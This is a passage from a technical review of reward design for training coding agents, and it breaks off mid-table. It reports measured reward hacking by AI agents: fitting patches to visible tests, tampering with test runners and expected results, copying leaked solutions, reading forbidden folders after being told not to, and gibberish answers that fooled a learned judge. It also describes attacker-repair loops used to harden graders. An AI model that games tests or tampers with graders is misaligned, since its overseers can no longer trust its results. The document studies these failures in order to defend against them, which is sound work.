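For the same amount of misranking, scorers that gave explanations too much credit also did 2.3 times as much damage as those that gave too little. An overly generous scorer can reward a bad habit and make it more common, whereas an overly strict one mostly fails to reward good examples. By this measure, the GPT-4o judge in the browsing audit is riskier than the benchmark rules despite its higher $J$, since it accepted 351 rollouts when only 295 had succeeded, while the rules accepted 197. That conclusion extrapolates from a small explanation task, however, and judges are not always too generous. The language-model judge in the explanation experiment scored slightly too low on the training tasks and did no measurable harm.

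Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, another model and several training settings. The sufficiency scorer reduced the true score in all ten repetitions, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the drop ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The audit indicated which scorers would cause harm and how, but not how much. No model in the experiment had more than about 4 billion parameters, and each gave a single written explanation instead of acting over many turns. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, found audits of scorers for agents but no studies of how the scorers' errors affect training.

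## How agents earn a pass without doing the task

A reward program can score every patch correctly and still reward behaviour the developer did not want, because it checks only the result, not how the agent produced it. Let the reward be $R(\tau) = g(s_T)$, where $s_T$ is the final state of rollout $\tau$ and $g$ is the program that checks it. Two rollouts that end with the same patch get the same reward and, under GRPO, the same advantage.

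Suppose one agent reads the calendar module and fixes the leap-year rule, while another finds the maintainers' fix in a leftover copy of the project's history and pastes it in. Both functions accept 29 February 2024, so both deserve to pass the tests. But training strengthens debugging in the first case and searching for answers in the second, and searching won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

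### Three routes to an unearned pass

An agent can pass the tests it can see by writing code that handles only those cases. Asked to fix a date checker, it might make the function return "valid" for the one date in the bug report and keep the faulty rule for all other dates. Hidden tests with other dates would catch this.

The agent can also alter the grader by changing the tests, the program that runs them or something else that the result depends on. A pass is then no longer evidence that the patch works, and adding tests does not help if the agent can change those too.

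Finally, an agent can copy an existing solution from the project's history, the web or files that the task's builders left accessible. If the copied patch is correct, no test of the final code can detect the copying.

These routes differ from ordinary test defects, where a wrong patch passes even though the agent was trying to fix the bug. The boundary is not always clear, because engineers have good reasons to read a project's history and look up documentation. Whether a lookup counts as a shortcut depends on what the developer wants the agent to learn from the task.

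### Shortcuts in Qwen's training rollouts

*The Verification Horizon* gives rare figures from a model's own training tasks. The Qwen team ran an automated review of rollouts by a Qwen-Turbo model, using records of the commands, files, tests and network connections behind each patch. The team had already removed later commits from the repositories' histories and disabled network access for tasks that did not need it. Overall, 59.99% of rollouts passed. The last column here follows from the other two and the overall rate:

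| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate | Share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | 25.8% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | 19.9% |
| Shaping the patch around the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% | 8.3% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% | 5.7% |
| Looking up an external fix | 7.03% | 61.69% | 7.2% |
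| Retrieving a solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | 5.2% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% | 2.9% |

Rollouts that retrieved a solution passed 12 percentage points more often than average, while those that tampered with the test-running program passed 19 points less often. The Qwen team concluded that hardening the environment had reduced the reward for several known shortcuts, but that agents could still gain reward by actively searching for solutions. The team therefore added a monitor that checks whole rollouts during training.

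A behaviour with a low pass rate can still be rewarded often. Rollouts that fitted the patch to visible tests passed less often than average, but were common enough to make up about a quarter of all passes. Some of those rollouts may contain ordinary engineering, because the review also flagged behaviour that only could be a shortcut.

The team also reported the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If a behaviour appears in a share $f$ of rollouts and passes at rate $p_b$, and the overall pass rate is $p$, then

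$$\phi = \frac{p_b - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}$$

For solution retrieval, this gives a correlation of $(0.1235/0.490) \times 0.212 = 0.054$, which is weak mainly because retrieval was rare. For tampering with the test-running program, the correlation is −0.113.

None of these figures measures how a behaviour affected an agent's chance of passing, because agents may behave differently on easy and hard tasks. In an invented example of 200 rollouts, half are on easy tasks, where no agent tampers and 90 rollouts pass. On the hard tasks, agents tamper in 20 rollouts, of which 8 pass, and work honestly in 80, of which 8 pass. Tampering's 40% pass rate is below the overall rate of 53%, but it is four times the rate for honest work on the hard tasks. GRPO compares rollouts of the same task, so it would reinforce the tampering.

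The bias could also be in the opposite direction for retrieval. Solutions may be easiest to find for popular projects, whose code the model may also know best, so some of those rollouts might have passed without retrieval. A developer could test this by comparing rollouts of the same task, or by blocking retrieval and rerunning the tasks.

### The gap between visible and hidden tests

Most other measurements come from evaluations, in which finished models attempt tasks without further training. These show what a model tends to do when a shortcut is available, but not what it would learn if trained on the reward.

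Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents received a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests then combined the features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would run one query that does both. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

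$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

Nearly every agent scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but hidden scores varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was roughly 43 to 48 points under three search strategies. Gaps also grew with task size. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although the fit was loose ($R^2 = 0.21$). Giving agents more attempts to refine their code did not reliably close the gap.

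Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table, but an agent that builds each feature honestly and fails to make them work together also gets a positive gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap came from incomplete work. The result matters for reward design in either case, because these programs would have earned nearly full reward if it had been based on the visible tests.

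### Shortcuts when honest work is possible

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) recorded shortcuts directly instead of inferring them from test scores. Agents cleaned data, searched logs, sped up programs and reconstructed files, and every task had an honest solution. The benchmark logged each command and file access, and rules sorted suspicious runs into six categories: the three routes above, skipping required steps, exploiting the way the grader reads answers, and trying to disrupt the grading. Manual checks of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs found three mistakes, all among the flagged runs.

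Across 13 models, the rate of such runs ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. All these models are now at least a year old. When Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, which required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts, the rate went up for all 13 models. It rose from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3.

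Training may affect how often models take shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and pretraining with R1-Zero, took shortcuts in only 0.6% of runs. R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning, whereas V3's later training relied mostly on supervised examples. The two training procedures also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Thaman then tested four changes to the environment, first one at a time and then together:

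| Change | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomise intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Verify each step | 4.4% |
| Restrict file access | 4.1% |
| Protect the grader and read answers strictly | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The success rate barely changed with all four changes in place, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. The 6.5% starting rate is higher than the simple average of the 13 models' published rates, about 4.6%, so the two sets of results are not closely comparable. If the four changes had acted independently, the combined rate would have been about 1.3%, based on their individual results. The measured rate was a little lower, which suggests that the changes mostly block different shortcuts.

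### Telling the agent not to cheat

A developer might hope to avoid this engineering by adding a sentence to the prompt. To test the idea, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted each task's reference solution and tests in a folder that the agent could find. A file monitor recorded every access, so no judge had to interpret what the agent did. Five agents attempted 89 command-line tasks under five prompts. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files:

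| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid an information leak | Do not access solutions or tests | Do not read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

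For four of the five models, the general warning roughly halved the rate and more specific warnings reduced it much further. Roth and colleagues regard the general warning as the most realistic test, because a developer who knew about a particular leak would remove it. Gemini did not improve until the prompt named the forbidden files. Its rate appeared to rise after the general warning, but this could be chance, since each figure comes from fewer than 90 runs.

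The first column probably overstates deliberate cheating. The planted folder's README described the files' purpose but did not forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The later columns involve clearer violations. After GLM-5.2 was told in the prompt not to read the folder's contents, it reasoned that running the scripts there might still be allowed. All these rates are lower bounds on reward hacking, because the monitor could not detect shortcuts outside the planted folder.

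An instruction that works in an evaluation may stop working during training, when the policy can learn from the reward to ignore it. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, told models about flaws in a coding environment and explicitly asked them not to exploit those flaws. The models still learned to exploit them during reinforcement learning.

### When training does and does not teach shortcuts

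Training with a flawed grader does not always teach a model to exploit it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a deliberate attempt to produce this behavior. The non-profit research group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader, and gave each problem a secure grader for comparison. It trained Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for flaws. In one run, the gap between the exploitable and secure scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent exploits in that run were genuine attempts at the task that had bugs but passed weak tests.

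The choice of model may explain part of this. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. Because Qwen rarely exploited flaws unless asked, reinforcement learning had few exploits to reward.

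Yudelson and Ivanov got a clear positive result with other models. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, they trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of exploitable coding environments. Both models reliably learned to hack the reward, and continued to do so in new environments with a different structure. Because the two projects used different models and different environments, we can't tell which of these explains the difference in results.

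Weak tests alone may do little damage. The small effect on short programs mentioned earlier comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang used GRPO to train the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. Five runs used the original tests for the reward, and five used about 105 extra tests per task. Each run lasted 400 steps.

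The original tests gave more reward, but accuracy on held-out tasks, scored with the extra tests, was almost the same. The 95% upper bound on the accuracy gap was 0.75 points. Close inspection confirmed that about half of the rewarded false positives were wrong programs. The rest failed the extra tests for other reasons, such as faults in those tests.

GRPO helps explain why the wrong programs did not spread. It does not favour a wrong program over a correct one when both pass, as with AppWorld's duplicate payment requests. In about 12% of groups with at least one pass, every program that passed was wrong, so the update favoured wrong code. But the untrained model already made the same mistakes, so they look more like ordinary errors than a learned exploit.

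This result applies only to weak tests, one of the three routes, because the agents had no repository history to search and no shared grader to tamper with. The programs were also short, and the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

### How copied examples can seed the behaviour

Fine-tuning a policy on a stronger model's rollouts before reinforcement learning can teach it shortcuts from those rollouts that it might otherwise never have tried.

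*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect with an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. Because the model can edit both files, it can pass without solving the puzzle. A separate program, not used in training, provides an exact check of the answer against the original numbers.

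The researchers first applied reinforcement learning to eight models directly, and only two learned to cheat. They then collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the editable test, about 1.2% of which were cheats. After fine-tuning on this set, the models that had not cheated before still almost never did. But during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B learned to cheat within about 100 steps, and at their peak they cheated on 80% to 90% of attempts. They also got worse at solving the puzzles honestly.

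The filter could not have prevented this. A cheat in this set is defined as a wrong answer that passes the test, so a filter that keeps every passing answer keeps every cheat. It also raises the share of cheats, because it removes only failures. Gupta and Joshi report that filtering with the true score instead removed the inherited behaviour.

The type of cheating also came from the examples. Qwen2.5-7B, which had been shown examples of o4-mini cheating, almost always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

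The effect varied between models. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after the same fine-tuning, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. In a further test with 2,000 examples, the researchers raised the share of cheats to 5%, 10% and 20%. All three small models in this test learned to cheat, generally sooner and more often when the share was higher.

Descriptions of reward hacking may also influence a model's behaviour. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). This could raise or lower how often the models hacked rewards. Developers should therefore check training data for shortcuts, but cannot assume that removing every example will leave the model unaware of them.

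### Separating the grader from the workspace

The first step, before training, is to make sure the agent cannot alter whatever decides its reward. Running the tests on a clean machine, as in the date-bug task, is not enough if the developer copies over the whole repository, because that includes any tests the agent has altered. It is safer to copy only the source files the task needs.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to look for ways to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without doing them. The models could not see the graders' code, but they found shortcuts in 409 of the tasks (22%). Some tasks had several unrelated flaws, so fixing the first one was not enough.

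Zeng and colleagues automated the separation, then ran a loop in which one agent attacks the grader and another repairs it. The attacker can read the grader's code, which helps a weaker model find flaws that a stronger one might exploit later. Each repair must pass a review, accept the known honest solutions and allow a new agent to solve the task from the instruction alone. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna for the loop and then tested the results with stronger models. These are the rates for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks:

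| Attempt by Claude Opus 5 | Original | After separation | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task when asked to | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Cheats when asked to, without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheats with descriptions of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheats after reading the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation blocked most known exploits but gave little protection against an agent that could read the grader's code. The repairs worked better against such an agent, but nearly two-thirds of its attacks still succeeded. A policy in training normally cannot read the grader's code, but it can learn about the grader from the rewards for thousands of attempts. The success rate for a single attack made without seeing the code may therefore understate the risk during training.

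Without the checks on each repair, the rate of honest solutions fell to 71.2%, because some repairs blocked legitimate work along with the exploits. Zeng and colleagues have not yet tested whether training on the repaired tasks reduces reward hacking.

### Removing leaked answers and holding out tests

Next, the developer should search the agent's workspace for answers. Later commits are the obvious leak, but the reference solution, expected outputs and files from building the task can also remain there. The fix to a public project is usually online, so the developer should also disable the network unless the task requires it. If the task does require it, the developer needs a record of what the agent accessed, because the final patch alone will not show whether the agent looked up the fix.

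Some tests should stay hidden from the agent, and SpecBench suggests how to choose them. Tests that combine features can reveal problems that tests of single features miss, provided the instruction asks for those combinations. Keeping another set of tests out of the reward entirely also helps, because the score on that set (an oracle score) can show when the policy is only learning to pass the other tests.

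A cheap audit can show which tasks need better tests. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran both the original and the extra tests on them:

$$\text{leakiness} = \frac{\text{programs that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones}}{\text{programs that pass the original tests}}$$

This score predicted where false positives would earn rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. The audit can identify only errors the starting model already makes. The score is also unreliable for tasks with few passing samples, since one or two programs may determine it.

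### Fuzzing the checker

Fuzzing means testing a program with many unusual or deliberately wrong inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to reward checkers for mathematics, tool calls and short programs. The method starts with answers of known quality, alters them systematically and runs each one through the checker and a stricter version of it. If the checker accepts an answer that the stricter version rejects, the developer inspects the case, repairs the checker and repeats the test with new alterations.

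Adding requirements to a checker one at a time shows which errors each one removes. Ray's simplest code checker accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs, partly because it passed programs that merely printed the expected text. Requiring the function to return the right value reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero. For tool calls, a checker that looked only for the required fields accepted 87% of wrong calls. Also checking the tool's name reduced this to 75%, and checking the values in the fields reduced it to 37%.

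These were small invented tasks with planted bugs, and the zeros apply only to the generated cases. A checker can also get a perfect score for the wrong reason. In one of Ray's tests, an existing validator accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not read any of them. To avoid favoring a checker that rejects everything, the developer should include correct answers in several formats and count unreadable answers separately from rejected ones.

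## Choosing between a check and a learned model, or combining them

A developer who has both a test suite and a trained classifier must decide which sets the reward. Most comparisons of the two come from mathematics, but one experiment trained the same coding agent under four different rewards.

### Tests, a classifier or both

Shum and colleagues ran this experiment with SWE-RM, their classifier that reads a whole rollout and estimates the chance that the patch passes the tests. They trained one agent on test results alone, one on SWE-RM's score alone, one on the two combined, and a fourth on the score from a poorly calibrated classifier. That classifier was about as good as SWE-RM at picking the best of several finished attempts but worse at separating successes from failures overall.

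All four agents started from the same Qwen3-30B-A3B model, already fine-tuned on recorded agent work, and used the OpenHands agent software. They made 16 attempts at each training task, with up to 100 turns each. The researchers removed tasks that were too easy or too hard.

After training, each agent made one attempt at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agent trained on the combined reward solved 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for the agent trained on tests alone. The tests-only agent improved slowly at first and levelled off early. The agent trained on SWE-RM alone improved faster at the start but made less progress later, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in the unchecked scores. They also tried the agents on four other benchmarks:

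| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated classifier | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The combined reward led on every benchmark, but by small margins. Its three-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is 15 of 500 tasks. If the two agents had different results on 100 of those tasks, the lead would be about 1.5 standard errors. The other benchmarks test the same trained agents, so we can't tell from them whether a second training run would repeat the result.

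The gain also has several possible explanations. SWE-RM may have compensated for bad tests, since nobody had checked the quality of most tests in the training tasks, or it may have distinguished between attempts with the same test result. The combined reward also penalized unfinished attempts, which may have helped by itself. The training tasks came from two of the collections that had supplied SWE-RM's own training data, so its scores may have been more accurate on these tasks than on unfamiliar repositories.

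The clearest result is in the last row of the table, where agents trained with the poor classifier solved only half to two-thirds as many tasks as the tests-only agent. That classifier had learned from 5,000 rollouts, all from a different model and a single collection of tasks, whereas SWE-RM had learned from about 100,000 varied ones. The result shows how much a bad learned reward can reduce an agent's performance, but because the training data also differed, it doesn't isolate calibration as the cause.

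### What the learned score can change

With $s$ as the classifier's score, between 0 and 1, the combined reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ s & \text{if the agent finishes but the tests fail} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent does not finish} \end{cases}$$

A resolved task earns at least 1 and a finished but unresolved one earns at most 1, so the classifier can't rank a finished failure above a success. It can still rank an unfinished attempt above a finished failure. For example, an unfinished attempt with a score of 0.9 earns 0.4, while a finished failure with a score of 0.3 earns 0.3.

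Training can make a failed patch more likely even when every passing patch earns a higher reward than every failing one. Suppose one of four patches passes the tests with a classifier score of 0.2, and the three failures score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The rewards are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.575. The failure that scored 0.9 is above the mean and gets an advantage of +0.67, whereas with tests alone it would have got −0.58. Encouraging this patch is useful if it was a correct repair that the tests rejected over a function name, but harmful if it was wrong.

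When every attempt fails, the classifier alone decides the ranking. Suppose all four agents finish, all four patches fail, and the scores are 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12. The mean is 0.105 and the standard deviation is 0.00866, so GRPO gives the last patch an advantage of

$$\frac{0.12 - 0.105}{0.00866} = +1.73$$

and each of the others −0.58. Now suppose that the fourth patch passes the tests and that the classifier gives all four a score of 0.10. The rewards are 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 1.10, and the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a gap of 0.02 and a gap of 1. Shum and colleagues used a variant called GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation), which calculates advantages in the same way, so their runs had this property too.

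A gap of 0.02 in the classifier's scores may be harmless noise, but if it reflects a habit that the classifier scores highly, such as a confident closing message, training on each group of failed attempts reinforces that habit. Removing the hardest tasks, as Shum and colleagues did, reduces the number of groups in which every attempt fails. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time fails all 16 attempts in about 19% of groups, compared with 1% for a task it solves 25% of the time.

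A developer can also change how the algorithm computes advantages. The table shows the effect on the fourth patch in the two examples:

| Calculation | Fails, 0.02 above the rest | Passes, 1.00 above the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the standard deviation | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Do not divide | +0.015 | +0.75 |
| Divide by the standard deviation or 0.1, whichever is larger | +0.15 | +1.73 |
| Skip groups whose rewards differ by less than 0.1 | no update | +1.73 |

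Gupta and Joshi describe two published variants of GRPO. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the size of the gap counts again, but a rare success on a hard task loses the extra weight that dividing gives it. DAPO discards groups in which all rewards are equal. A classifier's scores rarely tie, so this filter would remove almost no groups when the reward is combined. The developer would have to apply it to the test results or set a minimum gap, as in the last row.

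Narrowing the range of the learned score protects groups with mixed results, but in a group of failures it helps only if the developer also stops dividing by the standard deviation. The method in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) sorts responses by whether they pass the rule, then rescales the learned scores in each set to fill a small fixed range, so that the rule dominates. With a range of 0.1, the four failing patches would get 0, 0, 0 and 0.1. If the algorithm then divides by the standard deviation, the last patch again gets +1.73.

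The learned score can still be useful in those groups, since the agent otherwise learns nothing from them. In one mathematics study that Gupta and Joshi cover, researchers used a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps, only when every attempt had failed. This avoided the reward hacking that occurred when such a model supplied the whole reward.

### Adding, gating and fallback

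Adding the score to the test result is one of three common ways to combine them. In gating, the learned score counts only after the tests pass. In fallback, the developer asks the model for a verdict only when the rule has rejected the attempt. With $t$ as the test result (1 or 0) and $m$ as the model's verdict (1 or 0), the rewards are

$$r_{\text{add}} = t + s, \qquad r_{\text{gate}} = t\,(1 + s), \qquad r_{\text{fallback}} = \max(t, m)$$

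An invented group of four attempts at the date bug shows how they differ. Here the model's verdict is 1 if its score is at least 0.5, and the last four columns give the GRPO advantages:

| Patch | Tests | Score | Tests alone | Adding | Gating | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct repair | pass | 0.8 | +1.00 | +1.29 | +1.29 | +0.58 |
| Deletes the date check | pass | 0.3 | +1.00 | +0.51 | +0.66 | +0.58 |
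| Correct repair with an unexpected function name | fail | 0.7 | −1.00 | −0.43 | −0.97 | +0.58 |
| Wrong repair | fail | 0.1 | −1.00 | −1.37 | −0.97 | −1.73 |

Fallback gives credit to the correct repair that the tests rejected but can't catch the deleted check, because the classifier scores only patches that fail the tests. Gating favours the proper repair over the deletion but barely helps the rejected repair. Adding helps a little with both errors. This assumes that the classifier scores the four patches sensibly.

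The weights in a sum can also let a failed patch earn more than a passing one. With $r = 0.3t + 0.7s$, a failed patch with a score of 0.9 earns 0.63, while a passing patch with a score of 0.4 earns 0.58. Masud and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums are common in software tasks. They advise against any that let other signals make up for failed tests, and prefer gating or filtering. One of their examples is Posterior-GRPO, a method for writing short programs that rewards good reasoning only if the program works.

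The three designs also differ in how much they expose the learned model to hacking. Under gating, an attempt that the model wrongly scores highly gets no reward unless it also passes the tests. Under adding, such an attempt can fail the tests and still get nearly as much reward as a weak success, and it can get the highest reward in a group of failures. Under fallback, it gets full reward even after the rule rejects it, because every rejected attempt goes to the model.

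Fallback reduces false negatives at the price of more false positives. If the rule and the model make independent errors, the combined rates are

$$f_-^{\text{fallback}} = f_-^{\text{rule}} \times f_-^{\text{model}}, \qquad f_+^{\text{fallback}} = f_+^{\text{rule}} + \big(1 - f_+^{\text{rule}}\big)\, f_+^{\text{model}}$$

If an attempt passes when either the benchmark rules or the GPT-4o judge accepts it, the error rates from the browsing audit by Lù and colleagues imply that the combination would reject only 7.5% of successes but accept 16.5% of failures, more than either scorer does alone. Its signal strength $J$ would be 0.76, higher than either scorer's. Whether the combination would be a better training reward depends on whether the policy can exploit the judge's errors.

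### Rules and models compared in mathematics

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful test of fallback, and it covers math problems with a single answer. The researchers first measured the errors of three widely used rule-based checkers on 8,000 answers to problems from four training sets. GPT-4o labeled each answer, and on a sample of 1,000 its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

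More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest of the four sets. A rule may fail to match equivalent answers, such as 180 minutes and 3 hours, or $0.5\pi$ and 90°. The rules rejected more of the correct answers from stronger models, because those models solved harder problems whose answers can take more forms. On general science questions, one of the checkers accepted only 47% of correct answers.

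Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using either rules alone or rules with a small language model as the fallback. They tried one such model as it was and another version of it that they had fine-tuned to judge answers. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, taken from the best point in each run:

| Reward | Average score | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | – |
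| Rules alone | 55.0 | None detected |
| Rules, then the original 1.5B model | 57.3 | None detected |
| Rules, then the fine-tuned 1.5B model | 55.6 | From about step 450 |

The original model added 2.3 points and made training take 25.7% longer. On the science questions, where the rules missed far more correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points. The advantage did not shrink as training continued, so more computation would not have made up for the missed answers.

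On answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But around step 450, the training reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, which the fine-tuned model accepted but the rules rejected.

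The original model was also vulnerable. When Huang and colleagues gave it answers made of empty symbols, it accepted 23.6% of them, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned version. They suspect that the policy was too weak to find the original model's flaw, so a stronger policy might have exploited it.

Another learned checker, xVerify, was harder to fool. It gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, and it accepted at most 1.1% of the main types of fake answer. When the fallback used xVerify, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. xVerify is also fine-tuned, so fine-tuning does not always make a checker easier to hack. Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning gives a policy more to manipulate, and they recommend checkers that answer directly. SWE-RM also answers directly, with only YES or NO, but nobody has shown that this protects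 a classifier that must read a hundred turns of tool output.

Other studies found gains of similar size. Gupta and Joshi report an improvement of 2.6 to 2.8 points from TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter fallback model that added 6% to the time per training step. In a separate comparison, using xVerify instead of a rule-based checker as the reward added only 0.8 points, although xVerify was far more accurate at classifying answers.

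### Matching the reward to the task

If a task has strong tests, the evidence favours using them as the main reward. The survey by Masud and colleagues supports this for software. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards directly on single answers, training Qwen3-8B on a mix of mathematics, code, translation and conversation. With each of three learned reward models that output a single score, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 32% to zero. With hand-chosen rewards, which checked the numerical answer in mathematics and ran tests for code, it rose to 95%, slightly above the 92% achieved with GPT-5 as a judge.

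With Llama-3.1-8B, however, the hand-chosen rewards lowered accuracy on the same problems from 61% to 42%, while the GPT-5 judge raised it to 72%. The checks were the same, so the difference must come from the model or from how it responded to the mixture of tasks. The case for tests is strong against a general preference model but weaker against a capable judge that nobody has yet fooled. If the developer also cares about readable code, gating is the safer way to reward readability, though the evidence comes from short programs and the arithmetic above.

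Many repositories have tests with gaps, and the obvious first step is to repair them. If many faults remain, the SWE-RM experiment favours adding a well-tested classifier's score to the test results, but this is moderate evidence at best because it rests on a small lead in one experiment. The choice should also depend on the kind of gap. Fallback suits tests that reject too many correct solutions, and gating suits tests that accept too many wrong ones, but neither has been compared directly with adding the classifier's score in agent training.

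For live websites, a judge is often the only practical scorer. OpenWebRL shows that an agent can learn from a well-chosen one. But it did not train an agent with a rule-based reward on the same tasks, so its results don't measure how much the judge's errors hurt the agent's performance. A program should still check whatever it can verify, as in Gaia2's combined scorer.

The evidence is weakest for goals that include taste. For web pages, a judge from the Qwen team that operates each page outperformed judges that only read code and looked at screenshots, but those experiments used the company's own models and benchmarks. In *The Verification Horizon*, the team also tried learning from users' reactions. A language model labelled software engineers' replies to a coding assistant in 125,528 conversations. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of the replies were negative and 3.5% were positive,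 because satisfied users usually moved on to the next request.

The team trained the policy directly on these labels, using a method that makes work users approved of more likely and work they rejected less likely. It did not train a reward model because it expected the policy to exploit differences between that model and what users want. Direct training raised the score on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations. This shows that user reactions contain useful information. But the benchmarks measured working code and instruction-following, so they provide little evidence about taste, and the team did not compare its method with a reward model trained on the same labels.

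Training sets often mix these kinds of task, and a developer can choose the reward separately for each one. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) does this for models that handle images and text, using a rule for questions with a definite answer and a reward model for the rest. Feng and colleagues automated the choice with RLAR, a system that uses GPT-5 to pick a scorer for each request from a library. If the library has nothing suitable, RLAR downloads a published reward model or writes a checking program. Llama's average score across all tasks was 41.7 with RLAR, compared with 39.9 with the GPT-5 judge and 33.6 with the hand-chosen rewards. GPT-5 also graded the conversations and part of the translations, which may favour RLAR and the GPT-5 judge. None of these tasks involved an agent.

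### Whether a fixed reward can last

The Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy becomes more capable, so developers must keep improving the scorer along with the agent. It reasons that a scorer only approximates what people want, and that people often can't fully state what they want until they see a result they dislike. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards cases where the approximation is wrong.

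The team's strongest evidence is a pair of training runs for coding agents. One used test results alone. The other also penalised rollouts that a monitor had flagged for shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix, and the team kept adding newly discovered shortcuts to the monitor's list. These are the averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

| Result | Tests alone | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
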